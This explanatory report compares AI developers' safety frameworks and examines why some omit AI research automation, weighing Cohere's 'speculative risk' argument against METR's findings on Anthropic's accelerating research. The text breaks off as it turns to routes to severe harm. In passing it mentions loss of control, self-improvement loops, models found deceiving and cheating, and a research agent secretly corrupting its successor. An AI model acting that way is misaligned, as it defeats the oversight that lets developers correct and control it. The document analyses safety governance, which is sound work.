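# Why some AI developers leave AI research automation out of their safety frameworks

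## Safety frameworks and the developers that leave out AI research automation

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. Developers use different names for documents with much the same purpose (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework). The three leading laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all include AI research automation among the risks. This means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, up to the whole process of building better AI. Several other developers leave it out, and most of them have not directly explained why. Their reasons must be inferred partly from what they wrote about related risks and partly from their rules for choosing which risks to include.

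### From threat model to safeguard

To write a safety framework, a developer starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model's capability could lead to severe harm. For example, someone with no training in biology asks a model for help, the model guides them through the steps where they would otherwise fail, and they end up with a biological weapon. The developer then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which this scenario becomes realistic enough to require stronger safeguards. Amazon sets it at a model whose interactive instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

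Evaluations test whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices and measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add a safeguard. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon promises not to release such a model to the public without appropriate measures to reduce the risk.

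*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between threshold and safeguard as an if-then rule. If a measurable sign of risk reaches a set level, the developer's protections must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the developer should pause development or deployment until they can. Real frameworks fall well short of this. The researchers scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

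The thresholds, tests and safeguards in a safety framework all depend on its initial list of risks. A developer that leaves a risk off the list sets no threshold for it and commits to no tests or safeguards. It may still run tests privately, since practice can differ from written commitments, but it has made no promise about that risk that outsiders could hold it to.

### The Seoul commitments

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list, shows that six of the other eight had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing governance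 practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. The passage on thresholds, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a safety nonprofit's report card on nine AI companies, allows a company to define the thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The passage doesn't list any risks, so under that passage alone, a company can leave out AI research automation and still keep its promise.

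Companies also revise their safety frameworks often, so any statement about which frameworks cover AI research automation needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4.

### Why the leading laboratories list it

Language models already generate training data, help design the reward functions used in training, and write a lot of ordinary research code. Frameworks that list AI research automation address a later stage, when AI systems do research at the level of human experts and speed up AI development as a whole. Their developers worry that AI capabilities, including the dangerous ones covered elsewhere in the same frameworks, could then grow or spread faster than anyone can build oversight and safeguards for them. Google DeepMind writes of the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

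The danger of automating AI research is indirect and depends on what the automated researcher helps to build and how quickly. A developer can therefore accept that the capability matters and still decline to give it its own category. Meta did so in 2025, when it treated AI research automation as an enabling capability, meaning one that does no harm itself but makes a harmful outcome achievable.

### Who covers it and who does not

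In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve developers, six treated AI research automation as a threat in its own right or as a named part of one. These were the leading laboratories, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Meta addressed it through an enabling capability. METR recorded no threats involving it for the other five (xAI, NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Cohere).

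Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all revised their frameworks since then. The last three companies' new versions matter for the table below. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its Frontier AI Framework in April 2026. In announcing it, Meta highlighted a new section on loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. xAI rewrote its framework at the end of December 2025 (xAI, 2025) and again with effect from 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). NVIDIA's document is *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which applies from August 2025.

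The last column of the table separates three kinds of omission. An omission is *stated* when the developer gives a reason for it. It is *implied* when the developer gives no reason, but its rules for choosing risks or its description of the document's scope suggest one. It is *silent* when the developer neither gives nor suggests a reason. Reasons supplied by critics or analysts do not change the label. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

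| Developer | Version | Risks covered | AI research automation | Kind of omission, and the sentence behind the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, automated AI R&D | Named category | None |
| Magic | As of December 2025 (METR) | Cyberoffence, AI R&D, autonomous replication, biological weapons | Named category | None |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Part of advanced autonomy | None |
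| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological, cybersecurity, loss of control | No category of its own; an enabling capability in the 2025 version | Implied. A risk must pass four tests, one of which requires a "causal pathway for the catastrophic outcome" |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Absent | Silent. The nearest remark, "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", concerns loss of control, which xAI covers |
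| NVIDIA (Simkin and colleagues) | August 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, discrimination at scale | Absent | Implied. "frontier AI models are not currently under development at NVIDIA" |
| G42 | As of December 2025 (METR) | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity | Absent | Implied, weakly. G42 calls this "an initial list" |
| Naver | As of December 2025 (METR) | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | Absent | Silent. No sentence on the point in METR's comparison |
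| Cohere | As of December 2025 (METR) | Malicious use, harmful outputs | Absent | Stated, as a general objection to speculative risks, which the next section takes up |
| Mistral, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek, Alibaba | None by June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | None | No framework | Does not arise |
| MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 (METR) | None | No framework | Does not arise |

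Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have no safety frameworks of their own, so they should not be counted as having decided to leave AI research automation out. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by June 2026. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a different set of commitments, drawn up by a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Those commitments include strengthening their assessment of misuse in "frontier fields".

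### Size and rank do not explain the difference

Microsoft, Amazon and Magic also include AI research automation in their safety frameworks, so concern about this risk is not limited to the leading laboratories that might seem closest to it. Amazon argues that automating AI research could speed up work on global problems but also the development of models that pose worse CBRN or cyber risks. Magic listed AI research automation as one of only four threat models and promised detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models.

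Microsoft is the more instructive case because it limits its framework to capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term, and leaves "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to research. The framework still covers AI research automation as part of "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without supervision. At the highest of Microsoft's four risk levels, AI research automation is the whole definition of advanced autonomy. Microsoft therefore found AI research automation concrete enough to describe in levels, but it has not yet set thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks that it added in 2026 and that other developers also list.

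The category also appears outside American companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) evaluates models in seven risk areas, including "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". It uses red lines for intolerable levels of risk and yellow lines for early warnings.

Stelling and colleagues argue that when one developer commits to a measure, that is evidence against the claim that the measure is impractical or premature. This seems right about practicality but is weaker as an argument about need. Amazon lists AI research automation as a risk, which shows that a company outside the top three can write a threshold for it. But this doesn't show whether a company with much weaker models, or no frontier models, has any use for one.

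### Four frameworks without the category

**NVIDIA.** The chip maker also publishes AI models, and its framework is mostly a general method for scoring product risk. Engineers first rate a model from 1 to 5 by its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings counts. Frontier models get a 5 automatically, which means a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. In the detailed assessment, each hazard receives a score:

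Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The scores run from 1 to 64. No rule in the formula excludes AI research automation, but sudden harms score higher than gradual ones. A permanent harm that happens instantly gets 4 points for severity (2 for duration and 2 for onset), while a permanent harm that builds up gradually gets 2.5. If every other factor is at its maximum, the sudden harm scores 64 in total and the gradual one scores 40. If faster AI development causes harm gradually, it would rank below a sudden cyberattack that is no worse in the end.

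Simkin and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, which may be why their list of hazards is short, since it would have applied to none of the company's models. They define a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence, so a company that stays slightly behind its rivals never builds one. But they still listed four hazards of frontier models, and wrote that for such models "we need to consider speculative risks that may or may not be present". Neither the lack of a frontier model nor a dislike of speculation can therefore explain why they chose those four and left out AI research automation. They do treat autonomy as something that makes other risks worse, and their possible controls include restricting models that set themselves new sub-goals or carry out long tasks.

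**G42.** This Abu Dhabi company has capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. It calls them an initial list, which implies that it expected to add more later but doesn't show how it judged any particular risk. However, G42 did not treat immature science as a reason to wait in at least one case. It notes that there is less prior research on the risks of biological design tools (specialised AI models for designing biological molecules), but still concludes that developing measures for them is critical.

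**Naver**, a South Korean internet company, covers loss of control and misuse in its safety framework. METR found that the framework sets no capability thresholds for any risk, so the lack of one for AI research automation is not specific to that risk. Naver may regard AI research automation as part of loss of control, but METR's comparison includes no statement from Naver that confirms or rules this out.

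**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote its framework of December 2025 to comply with California's law on frontier AI. That framework had two headings, malicious use and loss of control. By June 2026 it had four risk domains, which match the four risks specified in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. xAI cites the Code as its guide. The Code places AI research automation under loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the possible sources of that risk. xAI copied the definition almost word for word but left out the sources. Probably xAI adopted the Code's headings, and AI research automation dropped out because it was only an item under one of them, but this is a guess that xAI has not confirmed.

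xAI does describe exact scenarios of losing control as speculative and hard to specify. It would be easy to borrow that phrase as its reason for leaving out AI research automation, and it would be a mistake, because xAI applies the phrase to a risk that it *includes*. Its testing follows the same pattern as its framework. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company sets out to assess malicious use, loss of control, CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute found no data on AI research automation in xAI's evaluations and recommended that the company add it.

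### What silence can support

If a safety framework omits AI research automation, it is safe to conclude that the developer has made no public commitment on it. Inferring an opinion from the omission, such as that Naver thinks the risk isn't real, requires evidence that the documents mostly lack. It also requires ruling out several more ordinary explanations.

One reason some developers leave out AI research automation is that their frameworks have no capability thresholds for any risk. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, are among the five that leave out AI research automation. Another reason is inertia. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks and tend to work from predefined categories. A company without a procedure for adding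 risks can leave one out for years without anyone having decided to.

Law is a third factor in which risks the frameworks list. In its change log, Microsoft links its 2026 revision, including the two new risks, to the EU Code and to new statutes in New York and California. xAI's move from two headings to four also appears to be linked to regulation. If companies add risks because regulators name them, a framework's list is poor evidence of what the company believes about any one risk.

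METR's comparison consists of a summary and selected quotations, so a developer could have explained an omission in a passage that METR did not need to quote. The labels for G42 and Naver are therefore less certain than those for xAI and NVIDIA.

Of the possible explanations, only ignorance of the risk looks weak, at least for frameworks from 2025 onwards. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, already gave AI research automation, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks, as an example of a capability for which developers set thresholds. Simkin and colleagues cite that comparison in NVIDIA's framework to support a point about security, but their own list of four hazards leaves AI research automation out. The text doesn't make clear whether they considered it and rejected it, or took the four hazards from elsewhere and never returned to the question.

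## The claim that the risk is speculative

METR found no threat involving AI research automation in the frameworks of five developers. Of these, only Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, gives a reason. In the post announcing its framework, Cohere (2025) wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks". "Speculative" can mean several things, and the strength of the argument depends on which meaning Cohere intends.

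### Cohere's passage

Cohere published version 1.0 of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* in February 2025. One part covers risk assurance, meaning the tests and reviews that show whether safeguards work. There, Cohere first says that other developers concentrate on catastrophic risks (its examples are radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication), set thresholds for them, and assess risks "speculated to arise when models attain specific capabilities". Its two examples of such capabilities are "the ability to perform autonomous research" and adding to biological risk.

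Cohere grants that long-term risks deserve consideration, but it finds the studies of whether these capabilities will arise and cause real harm "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It writes that many of them lack a clear threat model or a developed way of gathering evidence, because the field is so new. Cohere therefore limits its own assurance work to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

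Cohere uses the broad term "autonomous research", which would also cover a model that ran chemistry experiments on its own. It very likely had AI research in mind, because it was describing other developers' frameworks, several of which cover AI research automation. But it objects to a whole class of risks and makes no separate argument about AI research automation.

Earlier in the framework, when explaining how it identifies risks, Cohere also limits its focus to those with "a high likelihood of occurring", given the tasks that language models do well and their inherent limitations. It sorts these risks into malicious use and harmful outputs in ordinary use. AI research automation fits neither group well, because a developer that uses a model to build a better one isn't acting maliciously, and all of the model's outputs may be correct.

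Cohere's rule for releasing models has a similar gap. The company considers a new model acceptable when tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it launched before. This works for known faults, since a model that has become more biased or less secure will do worse than its predecessor. But a new capability isn't a regression, so the rule would give Cohere no reason to hold back a model that had become good at AI research.

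Version 1.0 appears to be still in force. Cohere promised to update it, but in December 2026 the announcement still described it as the first published version. An old, unedited post is weak evidence by itself, but METR's December 2025 list of frameworks also supports this conclusion, with a "last updated" entry for each of the three leading laboratories and none for Cohere. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that the company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has since said that the risks of AI are real and that solutions will come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. Their report doesn't discuss research automation, so it doesn't settle whether Cohere still holds its 2025 position.

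### Meta's "theoretical risks"

Meta (2025) used a similar word, "theoretical", in its first framework, published the same month. Meta argued that starting from catastrophic outcomes let it concentrate on the most urgent ones, which it took to be in cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, rather than spread its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks from particular capabilities" that its technology might not plausibly present.

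In that sentence, Meta was objecting to developers writing frameworks by listing worrying capabilities first and then asking what harm they could do. It wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". Other developers define the risk from AI research automation by capability, so a reader might apply Meta's sentence to it, but Meta did not mention that or any other capability there.

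A risk can also stop being theoretical quite quickly. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He meant deception, cheating and models' awareness of their situation, for which researchers had begun to find empirical evidence within twelve months. These findings have no direct bearing on research automation, but they do mean that a developer who sets a risk aside as theoretical needs to check again fairly often.

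### Three arguments in one word

"Speculative" could mean that the capability does not exist, that its consequences are unproven, or that nobody can estimate its probability. Each meaning leads to a different argument for leaving AI research automation out of safety frameworks, and each argument depends on a premise about the world and one about what frameworks are for.

| Meaning of "speculative" | Premise about AI research automation | Premise about safety frameworks |
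|---|---|---|
| The capability does not exist | No AI system can do AI research by itself | A framework should cover only what models can already do |
| The consequences are unproven | Nobody has shown that automating AI research leads to severe harm | A framework should leave a risk out until somebody has |
| The probability is unknown | Nobody can put a defensible probability on the harm | A developer needs such a probability before it can plan for a risk |

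Cohere's text supports all three readings to some extent, but not the simpler one that the company leaves out whatever is unlikely. In a table of four example harms, Cohere rates a writing assistant that produces stories involving child sexual abuse as low in likelihood and very high in severity. It rates malware as low in likelihood and high to very high in severity. Both likelihoods are low because businesses usually control what their staff may do with internal tools.

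Cohere could reply that these ratings describe harm in an office with the employer's controls in place, whereas its "high likelihood" rule describes what the model itself can do. A model can write malware whether or not an employer lets anyone ask for it. This reply seems fair, and it clarifies that Cohere lists a harm when language models already have the ability to cause it. On this reading, Cohere relies mostly on the first meaning of "speculative", which events since February 2025 have tested most.

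### Can AI systems do AI research?

The best public numbers come from Anthropic, which announced an index of its own research automation on 17 September 2026. Raj describes the index's scale in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic took the scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, and it runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

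In February 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic measured its own use of AI, and it used its own model to do so. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the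 levels of AI involvement. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, the index will be too high, and the public has no independent ratings to compare it with. A category count also doesn't show which tasks matter most, since fixing a failed training run and finding a better training method could both count as work that Claude "leads".

Other, cruder figures are consistent with this. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, the volume of code is a poor measure of research, and people still have to review the code. The Decoder reports that this review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

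None of this amounts to a model that does research entirely by itself. METR, which studied Anthropic's research from the inside in late 2026, concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, relayed that finding in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI also treats the full capability as something still to come. It is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

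Whether the factual premise holds depends on how strictly one reads "autonomous research". If it means research with no human involved, the premise was true in 2025 and would still be true at the end of 2026. If it means AI doing a large share of research tasks under supervision, the premise was probably true when Cohere wrote and for about a year afterwards, but became false within the next six months. The looser reading is closer to the risk most frameworks are meant to address, since AI development can speed up long before AI can do research without people.

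The premise about frameworks is weaker. Developers write if-then rules to choose safeguards before a model needs them. A framework limited to what models can already do loses that advantage, and the jump from under 1% to 26% shows how little time a developer might have to catch up. Anthropic's numbers describe only Anthropic's models, and Cohere could say that its own are far less capable. But that would be an argument about Cohere's position in the industry, not about whether the risk is speculative.

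### Does it make AI development faster?

The second meaning of "speculative" is that the capability may exist but its consequences are unproven. Proving them requires showing both that automated research speeds up AI development and that faster development leads to severe harm. The next section examines the second step. Until late 2026, the evidence on the first step was mostly developers' self-reports.

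METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. It had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including benchmark scores, computing use and results for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

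METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled overall and the causes simply add up, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

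There are good reasons to treat these numbers cautiously. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and usage credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's own team also disagreed about parts of the assessment.

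Even so, an outside group with unusual access has measured an acceleration and judged that AI caused most of it. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, though he says it is "hard to say exactly how much". This first step is now better described as uncertain in size than as speculative.

### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

The larger fear is a feedback loop. If a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to AI, its next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Recursive self-improvement is the complete form of this loop, in which a model designs and builds its successor without human help.

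A doubling of the pace does not show that such a loop is running. Suppose a developer used to make one unit of progress a year. If AI assistance doubles the pace only once, the developer makes 2 units in each of the next three years, or 6 in all. If the pace doubles again every year, the developer makes 2, then 4, then 8, or 14 in all. After the first year, both totals are 2. METR had about one year of data from after the change in pace, so its main result does little to distinguish the two cases.

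METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time, The Indian Express reports. Successive estimates of the acceleration have also risen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, traces them from at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and then to METR's 1.9. One would expect such a rise if the acceleration were still increasing. But METR attributed its higher figure to including newer, unreleased models, and all three estimates lie within METR's confidence interval, so the rise could also be noise.

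Sceptics can argue that the models Anthropic has released, taken alone, show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting acceleration. thezvi always doubted this reading but calls it a valid claim on the public data, and thinks the unreleased models rule it out. If he is right, the case for a lasting acceleration depends on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

There is also a mechanical reason why the loop might stay weak. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then:

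Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, though the figure comes from informal Slack polls that METR considered very weak evidence. If, for illustration, AI made half of all research work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. If AI made 90% of the work 12 times faster, the overall speed-up would be about 5.7 times. This is a reason to worry, because the human part of the process limits progress while it remains large, but gains could come quickly as it shrinks.

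Anthropic has published three scenarios for AI progress, which The Decoder summarises. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because of energy or chip shortages. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. It places itself in the second scenario, in which efficiency keeps rising while people choose the direction. The third is full recursive self-improvement. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it said its understanding of bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it had no confidence in this conclusion.

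People with good access also disagree about how far AI research automation has already gone. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that in August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached it. After METR's report appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading the threshold "has already been crossed". The self-sustaining loop is therefore still a forecast, and it is the one part of the subject that "speculative" still describes accurately. A developer that used the word only for the loop could defend that description, but it would also have to argue that a framework should leave out forecasts. Most thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks began as forecasts too.

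### Cohere's complaint about the studies

Cohere's criticism of the research has held up better than its assumption about what models can do. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

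Transparency was also a problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Cohere had complained of immature and opaque studies a year earlier, and Anthropic's study fit that description even though Anthropic was one of the developers best placed to produce a better one.

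Cohere treats these flaws as a reason to concentrate on other risks, but they don't support that conclusion. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Correcting that error would make the risk look larger. Poor methods leave a developer less sure how big a risk is, so it should take bad outcomes more seriously as well as good ones.

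Cohere's one worked example of immature research is the study of how language models increase biological risk, and it makes two sensible demands of that work. It argues that the studies "fail to account for entire risk chains beyond access to information". Someone who learns how to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Cohere adds that the studies don't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. If a search engine would have given the same answer, the model has added little.

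The first carries over to AI research automation only in part. The risk there also depends on a chain of steps: AI does research tasks, development speeds up, dangerous capabilities arrive before safeguards are ready, and harm follows. The evidence from 2026 covers the first two steps and little of the rest. But while researchers studying biological risk have to imagine an attacker and simulate what that person would do, the early steps in research automation are ordinary events inside AI companies. A developer can observe them in its own records, as Anthropic did. Cohere could do the same with its own models at modest cost and would then have something "observable today" to report, even if it found that its models contribute very little.

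METR tried to meet the second demand, for a comparison with what would happen without the model. It compared Anthropic's progress with the company's earlier rate and checked whether computing power or other causes could explain the difference. This is weaker than a controlled experiment, since many other things at Anthropic changed after October 2025, and outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Still, METR asked the question that Cohere wanted the biology researchers to ask.

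### Planning without a probability

The third meaning of "speculative" is that nobody can say how likely the harm is. The evidence for this is strong. Meta wrote in 2025 of "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI capabilities would develop and when. More than a year later, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only narrow the company's *current* acceleration to between 1.3 and 3 times. Giving a precise probability that automated research will end in catastrophe would require knowing much more than this.

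Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes this argument from outside the field. Its two authors disclaim any special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims in environmental politics. They urge readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They still think AI brings real risks, which its makers and governments need to account for, and they don't conclude that developers may ignore what they can't quantify.

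That seems the right way round, because a threshold is conditional. A developer that promises stronger security once its models can do a certain share of its research doesn't have to know whether that day will come. If it never comes, the developer has spent some effort writing the rule and running the tests. The argument that the risk is speculative is strongest when applied to priorities, because probability matters more for deciding what to do first. A company with a small safety team can't prepare for everything, so Meta's point about spreading effort too thinly has some force there. But setting priorities takes only a rough ranking, which developers routinely make without precise probabilities.

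Cohere's table rates the likelihood of harms in words such as "low" and "medium to high", which it offers as illustrations. It rates the likelihood of discriminatory outputs, for example from a tool that summarises job applicants' résumés, as high because "there is a large body of research on this potential harm". But the amount of research on a harm is a poor guide to how often the harm will happen. A developer that rates likelihood this way will rank well-studied harms near the top and new ones near the bottom, whatever the true odds, and AI research automation had barely been studied when Cohere drew up its list.

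## The claim that no concrete path to harm has been shown

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, a developer can still ask how faster research would hurt anyone. None of the companies that omit AI research automation has said outright that no path leads from it to disaster. Cohere complained in general terms that many risk studies lack a clear threat model. Meta came closer in February 2025, when it published rules that included a risk only if Meta could trace a path from the technology to a catastrophe. It didn't explain how it had applied the rules to AI research automation, so the objection is only implied.

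### Meta's four tests

Meta began its 2025 framework with the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each one it wrote threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to bring the outcome about, and listed the abilities the model would need. An outcome belonged in the framework only if it passed four tests:

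- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe and define at least one scenario along it that it can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be devastating, large in scale and possibly irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently cause the same harm, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using "existing tools and resources".
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

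The first test is easier to pass than the phrase "no path has been shown" suggests. Meta wanted a path that it could describe and partly simulate. It didn't ask for evidence that anyone had followed the path, and it noted that its chosen outcomes "do not reflect current capabilities of our models". It also accepted that a scenario covers only one essential part of the path to catastrophe. If a model could carry out that part, Meta would pause development and look for any remaining barriers.

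Two of Meta's rules outside the four tests are harder for AI research automation to meet. Meta limited the whole framework to catastrophes that could arise "as a direct result" of developing or releasing a model. It also reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected that it was unclear whether a model would qualify if another model or a small group of experts could do the same thing. It also pointed out that a model had to have every enabling capability for a threat, so one that helped with a single important step would not qualify.

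These rules can miss harm that AI research automation contributes to. Suppose a company uses model A to design model B, and B then helps someone make a weapon. A tester who checks A for weapons skills may find nothing, because A has only done research, even though B would not exist without A.

### Research automation as an amplifier

The best case for leaving AI research automation out treats it as an amplifier of other risks. It runs as follows:

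1. Faster AI research injures nobody until one of the resulting models helps to cause harm.
2. That harm will be of a kind the framework already covers, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack.
3. The developer tests every new model for the relevant abilities, however quickly the model arrived.
4. A separate category for research automation therefore adds no protection.

Supporters of this argument can point out that more chips and bigger budgets also speed up AI development, and developers don't list those as catastrophic risks.

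Meta's one mention of the subject in 2025 fits this view. In a passage on preparing a model for testing, Meta said its testers allow for the extra tools an attacker might add to the model and "also account for enabling capabilities, such as automated AI R&D", which might make the model easier to improve. So if an attacker could download a Meta model and have it upgrade itself, Meta would consider the upgrade when judging whether the model could help with a weapon. This is a sensible precaution for a company that releases models openly, but it covers only what attackers might do with a model, not what happens when Meta's own staff use one to build its successor. Meta also published examples of the enabling capabilities behind its eight threat scenarios, and AI research automation isn't among them.

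Amazon accepts the first premise but rejects the conclusion. Its threshold is AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risk. Amazon already has categories for the examples in the definition, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but it thinks the ability to reach those risks faster deserves its own tests.

Amazon's safeguards fit the risk less well than its threshold does. Its promise is about deployment, and the protection it gives as an example stops malicious users from drawing out the dangerous ability. But a company that automates its own research does so before release and without any malicious user.

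The amplifier argument depends on its second and third premises, and both can fail. The second assumes that the list of harms is complete, but Meta's 2025 list had no category covering a research agent that secretly corrupts the next model. The third assumes that testing keeps pace with development. The comparison with chips is also weaker than it looks, because people still do the research when a developer adds chips. Automation speeds up the research but also removes some of the people who would notice problems.

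### Four routes to severe harm

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to spell out how automated research could lead to disaster. The group came from both Western and Chinese institutions and drew on a two-day workshop where 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government broadly agreed on how the risks might arise.

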